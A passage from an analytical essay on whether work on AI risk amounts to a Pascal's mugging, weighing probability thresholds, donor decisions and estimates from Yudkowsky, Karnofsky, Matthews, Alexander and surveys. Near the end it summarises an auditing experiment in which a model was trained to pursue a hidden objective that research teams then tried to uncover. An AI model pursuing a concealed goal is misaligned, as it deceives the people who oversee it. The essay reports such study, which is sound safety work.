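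The critic is right that the last estimate has to be the chance that success depended on MIRI, because a later success could owe something to MIRI and still have happened without it. The first three estimates multiply to 25.6 per cent, so if the last one is 1 per cent instead of 30, the whole effort has a chance of about 1 in 390. If it is 0.2 per cent, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000, the level at which Yudkowsky had promised to disown the talk. His distinction between the whole effort and a donation is sound, but whether MIRI passes his test depends almost entirely on the last estimate, which nobody could measure.

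A commenter under the essay suggested how people might at least improve such an estimate. Before starting a business, he had entered a programming competition to find out how good he was. Donors can't test themselves this way, but they can ask an organisation's researchers for achievements in mathematics or computer science that outsiders can judge.

### Who makes the difference

Some people defend work on AI risk by pointing only to how likely a catastrophe is. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is a normal probability, and that even 1 per cent is about the share of people who have red hair or celiac disease. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that p(doom), someone's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, is the wrong number to look at.

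In his example, everyone knows that God will toss a coin at the end of time and send all of humanity to heaven or to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. The offer is still a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50 per cent. The relevant probability is the chance that handing over your wallet changes the result, which is tiny because the stranger almost certainly cannot affect the coin.

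The example refutes the defence based on p(doom), but not Yudkowsky's distinction. Paying the stranger is the whole effort, and it has only a tiny chance of working. If he is a fraud, more people paying him won't help, whereas a million donations of $100 could pay for a research programme. One reply to Thornley made a similar point. If many small actions together change the risk substantially, a rule that forbids each of them leaves everyone worse off, so it can't be a good objection that one person's share is small.

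Other replies questioned whether anyone makes the mistake. One commenter said that people who cite p(doom) are usually discussing what society or the US government should do, and assume that a large effort could reduce the risk. Thornley accepted this assumption for governments but thought it too doubtful for individuals. Another commenter said that everyone he knew who declined to donate to AI safety already gave low personal influence as the reason. A third pointed out that work on AI safety also has some chance of causing a catastrophe, and Thornley agreed that people should take this into account.

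Thornley thinks an individual's chance is high enough to act on, because his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because each additional person in the chain lowers the chance of success. If each of four people had a 1 in 100 chance of persuading the next, the message would have a 1 in 100 million chance of getting through. Someone who can talk directly to a legislator's staff has a much better chance.

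Even a 1 in 100 million chance may not be absurdly low by the standards of ordinary public life. In *If elections aren't a Pascal's mugging, existential risk shouldn't be either* (2012), Robert Wiblin put the chance that a campaign volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He had never heard anyone dismiss campaigning on the grounds that it combines a low probability with a large benefit. He guessed that a talented person who spent their life trying to prevent a global catastrophe would have a chance of success ten or a hundred times smaller, but that the benefit would be far larger.

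The comparison shows that people accept odds like these, but perhaps for other reasons. As a commenter on Thornley's argument noted, voters help keep democracy going even when their own vote doesn't change the result. Past vote totals also help estimate the odds that one vote will be decisive, while there is no such record for human extinction. A commenter on Wiblin's post added that counting the guesses in a speculative claim gives only an upper limit on its probability, because some guesses may go unnoticed.

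Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, gives examples with better data in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of an engine failure. Pilots still rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off, and nobody considers this a case of Pascal's mugging. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to destroy civilisation, although the chance of such an impact is only about 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century. Lewis concludes that a chance of one in a million or more is never too small to act on in principle, though acting on it may still not be worthwhile. He would treat a chance of 10⁻¹⁰ as reasonably Pascalian.

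But a pilot's rehearsal takes only hours, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about people who devote their lives to work that is unlikely to succeed. Lewis's examples show that small probabilities can justify precautions, but not how large a probability has to be to justify a career.

### The trouble with thresholds

The same risk can fall on either side of a threshold depending on how it is divided. A danger of 1 per cent per century is about 1 in 5 billion per minute. Lewis estimates that a pedestrian in Britain who crosses a road without looking has about an 8 in a million chance of serious injury. A person who did this once a day for sixty years would have about a 16 per cent chance of serious injury, so a rule that let them ignore the risk of each crossing would be terrible advice. Wiblin makes the same point about groups. If people followed a threshold, one person could reject a project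 that a hundred people would go ahead with, because the group's combined chance is about a hundred times larger.

Yudkowsky avoids the worst of this by judging the whole effort, but he has to decide what counts as the whole effort. It could be one theorem, all of MIRI's research, or everything anyone does to prevent an AI catastrophe. The theorem might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering and the combined work a 1 in 10 chance. The essay gives no rule for choosing among them, and a critic and a supporter of MIRI would probably choose differently.

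Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty arises wherever the threshold is set. They imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like an excellent deal. The person accepts 50,000 swaps, is left with a probability below 10⁻²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

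There are only three ways to respond:

- A reckless theory accepts the final ticket. It will give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough payoff.
- A timid theory rejects one of the swaps. At some point it refuses a slight drop in probability however much larger the payoff becomes.
- A non-transitive theory approves every swap and still prefers the first ticket to the last. It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

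Someone who ignored every chance below 1 in 10,000 would be timid. They would accept 9,205 swaps and refuse the next because it would take the probability just below their cutoff. They could also still favor long shots, since a chance slightly above 1 in 10,000 could outweigh any certain benefit if the payoff were large enough.

The rule also depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A one-half chance of ten happy years of life could be described as a single outcome, or as a vast number of slightly different lives, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. But close to the threshold, their version can still rank a chance of creating one good life above an almost identical chance of creating 10⁸⁰ of them.

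A different form of timidity caps how valuable an outcome can be. The value of helping people here may then depend on how well things went in remote galaxies long ago. If the universe already contained enough good, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

Recklessness is no easier to accept. A gamble might offer a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every prize is finite. A reckless person would trade whatever they won for a new ticket to the same gamble, even though the new ticket is no better than their first.

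So Yudkowsky can't present his refusal to act on tiny chances as a correction to expected value without drawbacks. It can still be a sensible rule of thumb for people who make bad estimates. If a medium-sized chance of the same benefit is available, nobody has to choose between recklessness and timidity, because the larger chance is better under every plausible theory.

Any rule for ignoring small probabilities also gives people a motive to call a probability small, as Yudkowsky suspected Fermi of doing. A commenter under the essay asked whether he was doing the same to Pascal by underestimating the probability that God exists. The question is fair, since the essay contains no argument about God. In the March exchange, a critic had pointed out that Pascal began with a probability of one half, and Yudkowsky agreed that the wager would make much more sense at that figure. So when he rejects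 the wager because its probability is low, he relies on an estimate that a believer won't share. His example of a god who admits only atheists is a better answer, because it works however likely the Christian God is.

### When every route looks hopeless

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The announcement was partly an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the problem of making advanced AI safe, and that doubling its chances of survival would only take them from 0 per cent to 0 per cent. He did not mean the zeros literally, but he no longer saw a medium-sized chance anywhere.

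Yudkowsky proposed that people aim for "dignity", which he measured by the log odds of survival. The odds are the probability of survival divided by the probability of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 adds about one bit, as does going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, but the second change adds about 167 times as much probability. Measuring progress in bits therefore doesn't make a tiny gain in probability any larger. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, accepted the goal for the sake of argument but criticized the framing as depressing and demotivating.

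Yudkowsky still rejected desperate gambles. He imagined someone arguing that they should assume their clever scheme will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. He answered that people never stop at one such assumption. If each has a 20 per cent chance of being true, three together have a 0.8 per cent chance, and the person is planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. He expected any survivors to be people who had prepared for the likely world and could take advantage of unexpected luck.

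In this situation, people can still use the argument from better alternatives to rank projects, because a 2 in 1,000 chance of success is better than a 1 in 1,000 chance whatever the future is worth. But the argument no longer explains why someone should work on AI risk rather than on something with a smaller but reliable benefit. If the whole route to a good outcome has only a tiny chance of working, and the size of the future is the only reason to pursue it, the work fits the essay's description of Pascal's wager.

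A commenter who quoted the 2013 essay in the discussion of the new post thought the chance of survival had not fallen that low. He said that a 1 in 100 chance would be far too high to justify giving up, but that multiplying a chance of one in 10 to the power of a googol by five would plainly not be worth the effort, which leaves an enormous range in between. In 2013 Yudkowsky was usually willing to ignore a one-off chance of 0.1 per cent, but in 2022 he thought humanity would die with more dignity if it tried a scheme whose chance of success looked closer to 0.1 per cent than to zero.

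## Whether the case for work on AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

People who call work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging may mean that its supporters argue from tiny probabilities. They may also mean that the probabilities really are tiny, whatever its supporters say. Someone can make a bad argument for a good cause, so evidence for the first claim isn't evidence for the second.

### Who argued from tiny probabilities

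In March 2013, a month before the essay, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky argued about this in the comments on *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a LessWrong post about Karnofsky's way of comparing charities. Karnofsky agreed with the post that a huge possible benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one. But he thought "a lot of readers" believed that mugging-type arguments were enough to make a donation outstanding. Yudkowsky asked who these readers were, and said he had invented the term "Pascal's mugging" for something he considered a fallacy. Another commenter proposed testing whether people would accept 3↑↑↑3 units of utility in exchange for everything in their bank accounts.

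The test is too narrow, because someone who would laugh at a stranger claiming magic powers might still accept the same arithmetic from a charity with a staff and a research programme. Karnofsky also had grounds for his claim. *People neglect small probability events*, an older LessWrong post, quotes a GiveWell interview with the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. GiveWell's interviewer said that some people thought the project worthwhile "even at an infinitesimal probability of success", and called this a Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky recalled in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that most of the MIRI supporters he met in his early years at GiveWell relied mainly on this argument, though MIRI itself consistently opposed it.

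A comment by Yudkowsky on the older post also suggests that people were using the argument. He wrote that he kept telling the Institute's people never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". He thought this answer sounded like an attempt to end the debate, and like something people say when their case is weak. He probably kept repeating the advice because some people were tempted to answer that way.

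In the 2013 exchange, a commenter offered another example, the claim that each dollar of funding saves eight lives. The claim came from the talk whose four estimates multiply to about 7 per cent. A 7 per cent chance of saving 7 billion people amounts to 490 million lives saved in expectation, so eight lives per dollar implies a total cost of about $60 million. The speaker, Anna Salamon, warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. She later lowered her estimate and said she would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

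The talk is poor evidence that supporters relied on tiny probabilities, because 7 per cent isn't tiny. A critic in *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS* replied with what he called a "Pascal Scam", in which someone claims a 50 per cent chance that 10³⁰ people will die unless he gets a lot of money. His listeners don't believe the 50 per cent, but they pay anyway because the stakes are so high. An argument can therefore be Pascalian for the donor even if it isn't for the speaker. Nobody seems to have asked the Institute's donors which probability they had in mind, so it's hard to say how common this was. Some supporters clearly did argue from tiny chances, but Karnofsky based his "a lot" on the people he happened to meet.

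### What Karnofsky objected to

Karnofsky starts from how good charities generally are and treats any estimate for a particular charity as a noisy measurement. Suppose charities' merits have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one charity is estimated at 10. If the estimate has a standard error of 1, the adjusted score is 10/(1 + 1²), or 5, but if the standard error is 10, the adjusted score is 10/(1 + 10²), or about 0.1. A very high estimate based on guesswork therefore hardly changes the ranking.

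The LessWrong post objected that this method implies absurdly low probabilities for particular events. Karnofsky replied that he was estimating how good one action is compared with others, which doesn't commit him to a probability for any event. He imagined one action with a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of saving 10³⁰ lives and another with an even chance of saving one life. Someone who prefers the first may be overestimating its chances, but may also be underestimating the second, because a person whose life is saved can help others, and this could eventually have an enormous effect. This is a fair point about comparing charities, but it defends ordinary charity by appealing to a small probability of an enormous impact, so it can't be a general objection to relying on such probabilities.

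Karnofsky's (2012) criticism was mainly about the organisation. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof that it was. He still thought there was a greater than 90 per cent chance that switching it on would end badly. He also thought the Institute had neglected a safer design, in which an AI works as a tool, much as Google Maps suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. So he thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but he doubted that this group would reduce the danger, and worried that its focus on AI systems that act for themselves would increase it.

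By January 2014 Karnofsky was looking into AI risk again, but he had not accepted the argument from future lives. In the transcript *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), he called existential risks "really low probabilities in general". He said that estimates of how many people will ever live are guesswork, and he questioned whether causing someone to exist is as good as saving a life. Yudkowsky didn't think the two were equal either, but he put the difference at less than a factor of ten, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵⁰ people.

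Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had misread the silence of experts. In 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on machine learning and found that many of their colleagues had not thought about the subject. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then attracted much more support than he expected, including from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The critics he read didn't use his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding successful actions, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools.

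By 2016 Karnofsky considered AI risk an outstanding cause for philanthropists. He says he changed his mind because he came to believe that the danger was more credible, and that fewer people were working on it, than he had assumed. None of his stated reasons concerns the size of the future. This is how Yudkowsky thinks such disputes should go. Karnofsky's explanation would make no sense if a Pascalian argument had persuaded him, because the evidence about experts would then have been irrelevant.

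### The dispute of 2015

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, attended the Effective Altruism Global conference at Google's campus in summer 2015. Effective altruists try to use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible, and Matthews had expected to hear mostly about global poverty and animal welfare. NextBillion's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) reprints the opening of his article, in which he says he came away worried.

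Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, quotes Matthews's passage about tiny probabilities. Matthews says attendees commonly told him that even a very small reduction in AI risk outweighs the fight against poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. He replied that a wizard could use the same logic to sell a spell against extinction for $10. Even if the wizard had only a 10⁻¹⁷ per cent chance of being right, the buyer would save about 10³² lives in expectation.

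The figure of 10⁵² lives is Bostrom's estimate of how many people could live if humanity learned to travel between the stars and to run human minds on computers. He gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, and considered reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom described it as a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰, which is too low by a factor of ten billion. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because the argument is so insensitive to its inputs.

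Matthews thought the probabilities were made up. A $1,000 donation to MIRI might reduce the risk by 10⁻¹⁷, which would make it a brilliant use of money, or by 10⁻⁶⁶, which would make it worthless, and he did not believe that anyone could tell which. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogs about rationality, answered him in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He wrote that nothing is ever as improbable as 10⁻⁶⁶, and to show why he multiplied the chances of a string of absurd events:

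| Event | Alexander's probability |
|---|---|
| A tornado picks up an AI researcher in a given second | 10⁻¹² |
| A meteorite hits him | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Terrorists blow him up | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The 2016 presidential candidates are Trump and Sanders | 10⁻⁴ |
| The election is a tie | 10⁻² |
| The researcher wins the Powerball lottery twice in a row | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The product is 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's lower figure. Alexander is right that people can't add zeros to a probability just because they dislike the result. Yudkowsky had complained about the same habit in his discussion of Fermi. Alexander also pointed out that an asteroid impact has a far higher probability than 10⁻⁶⁶ and that astronomers can estimate it, so Matthews would still have to explain why the argument from future lives fails for asteroids.

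But Alexander's table concerns the probability of events, whereas a donor needs to know the net effect of a donation, which is the chance that it prevents a catastrophe minus the chance that it causes one. Both chances could be well above 10⁻⁶⁶ and still nearly cancel, or the chance of causing a catastrophe could be larger. Harm is a realistic possibility. In 2026 a commenter on the EA Forum's copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* suggested that early advocates of AI safety may have made the race to build advanced AI start sooner, by helping DeepMind's founders meet and encouraging the creation of OpenAI.

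Alexander's defence also shows what is wrong with the calculation, which is that no realistic evidence about MIRI could change the result. If 10⁵² lives are at stake, a $1,000 donation to MIRI saves more lives in expectation than a charity that saves one life for $1,000, unless the donation's chance of success is below 10⁻⁵². By Alexander's standards, hardly anything is that improbable. Yudkowsky objects to arguments of this kind. Alexander says the AI risk movement neither depends on the argument nor uses it often, which is hard to reconcile with what Matthews heard at the conference. Alexander himself didn't follow the argument all the way. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk, and admitted he couldn't justify the limit except as a way to stay sane.

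A better objection to Bostrom's figure, developed by the philosopher David Thorstad, is that humanity has to survive long enough to produce all those people. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in every century. If humanity gets safely through this century, it can expect to survive about ten centuries in total, counting this one. Removing all of this century's risk is therefore worth 10 per cent of ten centuries, or one century. With a constant risk of 1 per cent, it is worth 1 per cent of a hundred centuries, which is also one century. The astronomical figures therefore require the risk to fall close to zero at some point and stay there. Someone who thinks that a Friendly AI would protect humanity from every other danger can accept this condition, but that is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

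Matthews has since withdrawn part of his criticism. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), he says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream scientists and financial institutions would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they are worse at prediction than he believed. He also works for Open Philanthropy, since renamed, which funds work on AI risk. But he does not return to the wizard or the 10⁵² lives. AI's rapid progress shows that his opponents were right about the technology, but it does not strengthen their argument from tiny probabilities.

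### How large the probabilities are

Yudkowsky's essay gives no probability of an AI catastrophe, but he gave estimates elsewhere. In his comment on the older LessWrong post, he wrote that existential risks from AI "are not under 5%". In an exchange with the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, he put the odds that badly designed AI wipes out humanity at easily more than 10 per cent. He also named a threshold for changing his priorities, which a person making a Pascalian argument could not do. If someone could show that the chance was below 1 per cent, he said, he would drop AI and work on other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology.

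Other people gave much lower estimates at the time. Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research, put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.01 per cent, or 1 in 10,000. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in the essay as his example of a chance too small to justify devoting one's life to it. If Nilsson was right, by Yudkowsky's rule people should not have spent their careers on the problem.

The typical estimate in later surveys is well above Nilsson's. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. The median estimate of the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen through people losing control of advanced AI, the median rose to 10 per cent. A narrower route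 to the same outcome can't be more probable, so many respondents evidently had no settled figure in mind. Only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those worried about AI may have been more inclined to answer.

The Forecasting Research Institute got lower figures from a 2022 tournament of specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI specialists' was about 3 per cent. The tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT, so these forecasts are old by the standards of the field. A good record on elections and wars may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a technology that doesn't yet exist.

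Even 0.38 per cent is 38 times as large as 1 in 10,000. It is below the 1 per cent at which Yudkowsky said he would drop AI, because other neglected dangers would then matter more. But the superforecasters thought nuclear war and engineered pathogens were even less likely to cause extinction, so on their figures AI would still come first among the risks they considered.

Yudkowsky now thinks the probability is very high. In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. The overall risk therefore also depends on whether somebody builds such a system. If there is a 50 per cent chance of that and Yudkowsky and Soares are 90 per cent likely to be right, the risk is at least 45 per cent. Their estimate is far above the median in either study, so it can't be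 taken as the view of the field. But people who disagree with them can still think the danger is well above Pascalian levels.

*The basic argument for AI safety*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that reasonable people should allow at least a 1 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, and that this is enough to make the danger urgent. A commenter disputed the risk itself. He thought that the prior probability for any single decade was far below 1 per cent, and that progress with language models was poor evidence that superintelligence was near, because they lack abilities such as learning to plan. That prior is reasonable for a decade picked at random from history, but much less so for one in which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, as Matthews reports they are.

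### Unreliable numbers and small chances of helping

Some critics reject all these figures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in 2024 that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. Forecasters have no earlier cases to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so they can only report their own judgement. A commenter on *People neglect small probability events* had made the related point years earlier that nobody can settle a bet on the end of civilisation, because the side betting that it will happen can never get paid.

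This objection to the method is a strong reason not to treat 5 per cent as a measurement. But it doesn't support the charge of Pascal's mugging, because a critic who says that nobody knows the probability can't also say that it is tiny. The risk could be anywhere in a wide range, and many people would pay for precautions under that kind of uncertainty, though they might reasonably refuse to let a calculation decide how much to pay.

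The mathematician John Baez raised a different objection to the method. In a passage that *People neglect small probability events* quotes, he imagined LessWrong readers asking whether a donation to the Singularity Institute might have a higher expected value than his other options. He agreed that such charities probably exist, but said that averages matter most to people who make the same small bet over and over, and that it can be wise to avoid risk when the stakes are high and the bet can't be repeated. This reasoning fits a person choosing between a pension and a gamble, but it is less convincing for donors who care only about the total good done, since each donor's bet is one of many on different causes.

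In 2026, people still called work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging often enough for Thornley to write a reply. As he argued, whether the charge holds depends on the chance that the work makes a difference rather than on the chance of catastrophe. The surveys don't help much with this because they collected estimates of how likely extinction is, not of how much additional work would reduce that likelihood.

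One of Matthews's readers centred his criticism on the chance of reducing the risk, so his argument applies even if the risk itself is 50 per cent. He conceded that AI had advanced far faster than he expected, but he couldn't name any breakthrough in alignment by MIRI or Redwood Research, a newer safety organisation. He suspected that companies would have done much of the useful research anyway, because customers want reliable products. He thought malaria nets and campaigns for farm animals might have been a better use of the money.

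Another commenter replied with an experiment on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Researchers had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and several teams tried to discover it. The teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while a team that could only chat with the model failed. The sceptic compared this to killing cancer cells in a petri dish, since the researchers had planted the objective themselves. The comparison is fair, but medical research also starts with petri dishes. The experiment is evidence that safety researchers can detect one kind of problem under favourable conditions, but a donor can't use it to judge whether the researchers' work has a 10 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe.

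Yudkowsky would regard the first figure as a reason to act and would usually ignore the second. In 2013 he warned against arguing that a risk is large and then giving MIRI only a tiny probability of helping to reduce it, which he called "a wrongheaded attempt at modesty". He argued that people should put more effort into a serious problem if hardly anyone is working on it. That makes sense if effort can solve the problem. But a low estimate of MIRI's chances needn't be modesty, since by 2022 Yudkowsky himself had concluded that humanity was not going to solve the problem in time.
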